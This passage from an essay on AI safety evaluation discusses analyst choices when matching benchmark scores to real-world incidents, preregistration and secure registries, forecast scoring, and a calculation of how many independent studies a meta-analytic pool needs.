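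Researchers also choose how to match benchmarks to incidents. They decide whether a deepfake scam counts against a model's fraud score, which database to use, how long to follow each model and how to measure usage. With five benchmarks and four ways of matching each one, there are 20 possible analyses. If these were independent and benchmark scores had no link to incidents, the chance of at least one significant result in the expected direction would be about 40%. Real analyses of the same data overlap, which lowers that chance, but researchers usually have far more than 20 options.

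Gringras listed 29 choices an analyst could make in the scaffold study and used nine of them to define 384 versions of the analysis. Using keywords instead of a language model to identify refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Preregistration would limit this freedom, but Gringras describes it as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. OpenAI's registered forecasts are an exception.

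A useful registration would fix these items before anyone sees the outcomes:

- the exact model versions and the source of their scores
- the rule that matches each benchmark category to a type of incident
- the incident database, the measure of usage and the follow-up period
- the treatment of ties, zero counts and late reports
- the forecasts, with intervals, and the simple forecasts they have to beat

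The people who assign incidents to categories shouldn't know the models' scores. When several matching rules are reasonable, researchers can register all of them and report every result. Later analysts can also search the registry for studies that were never published.

Some forecasts and test materials are too sensitive to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure registry, with restricted access and independent review of each study's methods before data collection begins. The way the institutes grade forecasts could bias them. Chan points out that penalising underestimates of a model's capabilities more heavily than overestimates would encourage developers to overestimate. Negative log-likelihood, the score Williams and colleagues used, avoids this because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the rate they believe.

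### How many independent studies a pool needs

A researcher planning a pool can calculate how many studies it needs. If k independent studies each have n models, the standard error of the average on Fisher's scale is

√((τ² + 1/(n − 3)) / k).

For a standard error of 0.1, k must be at least (τ² + 1/(n − 3)) / 0.01. The table uses a τ of 0.2, a moderate amount of real variation between studies.

| Models per study | Studies needed | Total model results |
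|---|---|---|
| 4 | 104 | 416 |
| 6 | 38 | 228 |
| 10 | 19 | 190 |
| 12 | 16 | 192 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 40 | 7 | 280 |

Studies of four models are very inefficient, because Fisher's formula effectively subtracts three models from each study. Very large studies are also inefficient, because the link varies between settings and each study shows it in only one. The total number of models needed is lowest with about 10 to 12 per study. If tau were 0.4, the pool would need 31 studies of ten models instead of 19.

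If the average correlation were 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, its 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.47, which would show that safety benchmarks have some predictive validity on average. The 95% range for the true correlation of a new benchmark or a new kind of harm would be wider, from −0.13 to 0.63, with about a 92% chance that the correlation is above zero. More studies would hardly narrow this wider range, because most of it comes from tau, the variation in true correlations between studies.

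These numbers depend heavily on the studies being independent. If the deviations of 19 ten-model studies from the overall average had a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the standard error would be 0.135 instead of 0.1. Reaching 0.1 would then take 203 studies, and with a correlation of 0.06 no number of studies would be enough.
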